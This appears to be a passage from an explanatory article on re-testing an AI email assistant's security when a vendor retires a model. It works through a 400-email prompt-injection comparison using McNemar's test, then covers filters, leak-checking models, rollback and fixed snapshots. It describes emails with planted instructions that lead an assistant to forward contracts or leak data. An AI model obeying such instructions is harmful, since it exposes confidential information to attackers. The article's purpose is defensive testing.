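In VentureBeat's October 2026 survey, 47% of respondents had replaced a model in production within a year, and 70% of those, or about a third of all respondents, needed weeks or more of extra work. The figures don't separate security testing from other work, such as rewriting prompts, but they suggest that the clause's 15 days for a minor version will often be too few to test a replacement.

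Developers had more time to prepare for a recent retirement. Zava notes that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that the snapshot claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 would retire on November 30, which gave them 61 days to move to Sonnet 5.5 or another model. OpenAI had also planned to shut down its Evals dashboard and API, which customers used to test models, on November 30. A team that relied on them would have had to rebuild its testing tools while testing a new model.

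The team should first make sure that its assistant calls the old snapshot by its full name, because the vendor may switch an alias to the new model before the tests are finished. The team then runs both models on the same cases, with the same prompt, settings and documents. Zava suggests comparing acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and the cost of each completed task. A security team would add a set of attacks to the cases.

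Suppose a company tries 400 emails with planted instructions on both models:

| | New model resisted | New model obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Old model resisted | 372 | 16 |
| Old model obeyed | 5 | 7 |

The old model obeyed 12 of the emails (3%) and the new one obeyed 23 (5.75%). If the company treated these as two separate samples, then by the usual test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 5.7% of the time, just above the customary 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

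McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, makes better use of the data because it compares the models case by case. On 379 emails the two models did the same thing, so those emails don't show which is safer. On the other 21, exactly one model obeyed. If the models were equally safe, each of these disagreements would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 5, in either direction, is

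2 × [C(21,16) + C(21,17) + … + C(21,21)] ÷ 2²¹ = 2 × 27,896 ÷ 2,097,152 ≈ 2.7%

where C(21,16) is the number of ways to choose 16 cases out of 21. The company therefore has fairly good evidence that the new model is easier to hijack, from the same 800 runs that looked inconclusive before.

Some of the 21 disagreements may be due to chance, because the models are non-deterministic. Chance produces disagreements in both directions, so it makes the test less sensitive without favoring either model. The company can rerun each of the 16 new failures ten times to find out which are consistent. It should not add those reruns to the table as new cases, because ten runs of one email are much weaker evidence than runs of ten different emails. Similar emails are also weaker evidence than unrelated ones. If 12 of the 16 failures came from translations of a single message, the company has found one new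 weakness, and the 2.7% overstates the evidence for a general decline.

A result above 5% would not have shown that the new model was safe. A split of 8 to 4, for example, gives 39%, but the new model could still be considerably worse. McNemar's test also doesn't establish whether either model meets the company's risk limit, which takes a separate calculation and usually a larger sample. The team should also read the failures, because one email that makes the assistant forward a contract matters more than fifteen that make it add a silly greeting.

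Before the old model retires, the company in this example could reject the successor and try another vendor's model, add a filter for the kinds of email that caused the new failures, or require approval before the assistant sends messages. Under GSA's clause, the agency could also send its results to the contractor and ask for a fix, though it might prefer to keep the test emails to itself.

### Filters, traffic and a way back

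The team also has to test the components around the model, because they were chosen or tuned for the old one. A filter that looks for confidential text in outgoing messages may miss it if the new model paraphrases more. A program that reads the model's answers may fail because of a small change in format, as happened with GPT-4 in 2023. If another model checks the assistant's conversations for leaks, the team needs to remeasure the checker's error rates on the new model's answers.

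It helps to run the attacks both with and without the filters. If the new model follows more planted instructions but the filters stop all of them, the assistant is as safe as before on that test. However, it depends more on the filters, so a later fault in them would do more damage.

Access rules need less testing than the model because software outside the model enforces them, and they should give the same result every time. But a new model may come with new features, such as web search or a connection to another service, and the vendor may turn these on by default. The team should list every tool the new version can use and compare that list with the old version's.

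After these tests, the company can give the new model a small share of real work. If the insurer sent it 5% of its 100,000 monthly conversations, or 5,000, a leak rate of 0.2% would mean about ten leaks a month, which reviewers checking a small sample could easily miss. A trial of this size is better for exposing obvious faults, such as tool calls that fail or answers that the filter keeps blocking. The insurer should assign each customer to one model, so that no conversation switches models halfway through. It should also start with the least dangerous tasks, perhaps questions about opening hours before questions about claims.

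The company should be able to switch back to the old model throughout the trial. It should save the old snapshot's name together with the matching prompt, settings and filter rules, since the old model may not work properly with the new prompt. An engineer should practise the switch before anyone needs it. Switching back doesn't recall an email that the new model has already sent to an attacker, so the logs should record which model handled each request. The team would need those records to find such emails and deal with the consequences.

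A team can't return to the old model once the vendor retires it. With 61 days' notice, a team that spends 30 days testing and 20 days moving its traffic has 11 days left in which it can still return. With 30 days' notice, the vendor would retire the old model before the team had moved any traffic. A company with an important assistant should therefore keep a second model ready, preferably from another vendor, and test it regularly. The company pays for this backup every month and may never use it, so it makes little sense for a tool whose work people could easily do by hand for a few days.

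### Fixed versions and security fixes

A fixed version keeps test results useful for longer. If a company tests its assistant in March and the snapshot doesn't change, an attack that failed consistently in March should still fail in June. This isn't guaranteed, because a vendor can change its filters and routing without changing the snapshot. But fixing the version removes the largest source of change and makes the remaining changes easier to trace.

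But a fixed version also keeps its weaknesses. In Google's tests, an attack that almost always succeeded against Gemini 2.0 succeeded only about half the time against Gemini 2.5. A company that stayed on the older model to keep its test results valid would have remained more vulnerable to that attack. Attackers also get more time to study a model that doesn't change. If they found new attacks, the success rate on the company's old test set would stay the same because the set doesn't include them.

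The cost of waiting depends on what an attacker can do. Suppose a company receives 2,000 malicious emails a year, its fixed version obeys 2% of them and the newer version would obey 0.5%. Each month of delay then leads to

2,000 ÷ 12 × (2% − 0.5%) = 2.5 additional successful attacks

Limiting the assistant's access reduces the cost of careful testing as well as the damage from an attack. If the assistant has full access and each successful attack costs $50,000, a month of testing adds $125,000 in losses. The same month adds $2,500 if the company restricts the assistant so that each successful attack costs $1,000.

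The calculation assumes that the newer version is safer, which the company doesn't know until it has tested that version. In the 400-email example, the new model was worse. The argument for a fixed version is strongest when the vendor's updates are hard to predict and the known weaknesses are minor. When criminals are already using an attack that the new version blocks, the company should shorten the tests and switch, as it would with an urgent patch for ordinary software.

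Vendors have a good reason to resist contracts that freeze everything. When a new attack starts spreading, customers will want the vendor to update its filter the same day, without waiting 30 days for approval. A sensible contract would keep the model fixed until the buyer has tested a replacement, but let the vendor change filters immediately and report the date afterward. GSA's clause comes close to this. Its main weakness is that the seven-day notice covers only changes for the worse. A filter update the vendor considers an improvement can also make old results invalid, so a private buyer should ask for a dated record of such updates too.

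A company can keep a fixed version only until the vendor retires it. The date in the name of the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot is September 29, 2025, so customers could use it for about 14 months. A company that skips every optional update will eventually have to make one large change on the vendor's schedule. It would do better to test each new version when it appears, even if it doesn't switch, so that it knows which version to move to when the retirement notice comes.

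An organization can avoid vendor changes by running a model with open weights on its own machines. The weights stay the same until someone replaces the file, which the organization can confirm with a content hash. The organization also controls the serving software, the numerical precision and the filters. It loses much of this control if it rents the same model from a hosting company, since the host can change everything around the weights.

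GSA exempts federal contractors from passing its rules on foreign control down to "fully open" models, whose makers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exemption doesn't cover models with only open weights.

Self-hosting also makes the organization responsible for security fixes. The serving program is ordinary software with version numbers, so the team can scan, patch and check it as usual. But nobody else will fix the model's tendency to obey planted instructions or block a new attack overnight, so the team has to write its own filter, train the model further or replace it with a newer one. A large bank may have people who can do this, but a small firm probably doesn't. The small firm may be safer with a hosted model that changes a few times a year than with a fixed one that nobody maintains. Each fix will also put the team's old test results out of date, although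 the team will know exactly when that happened and can restore the previous version at any time.
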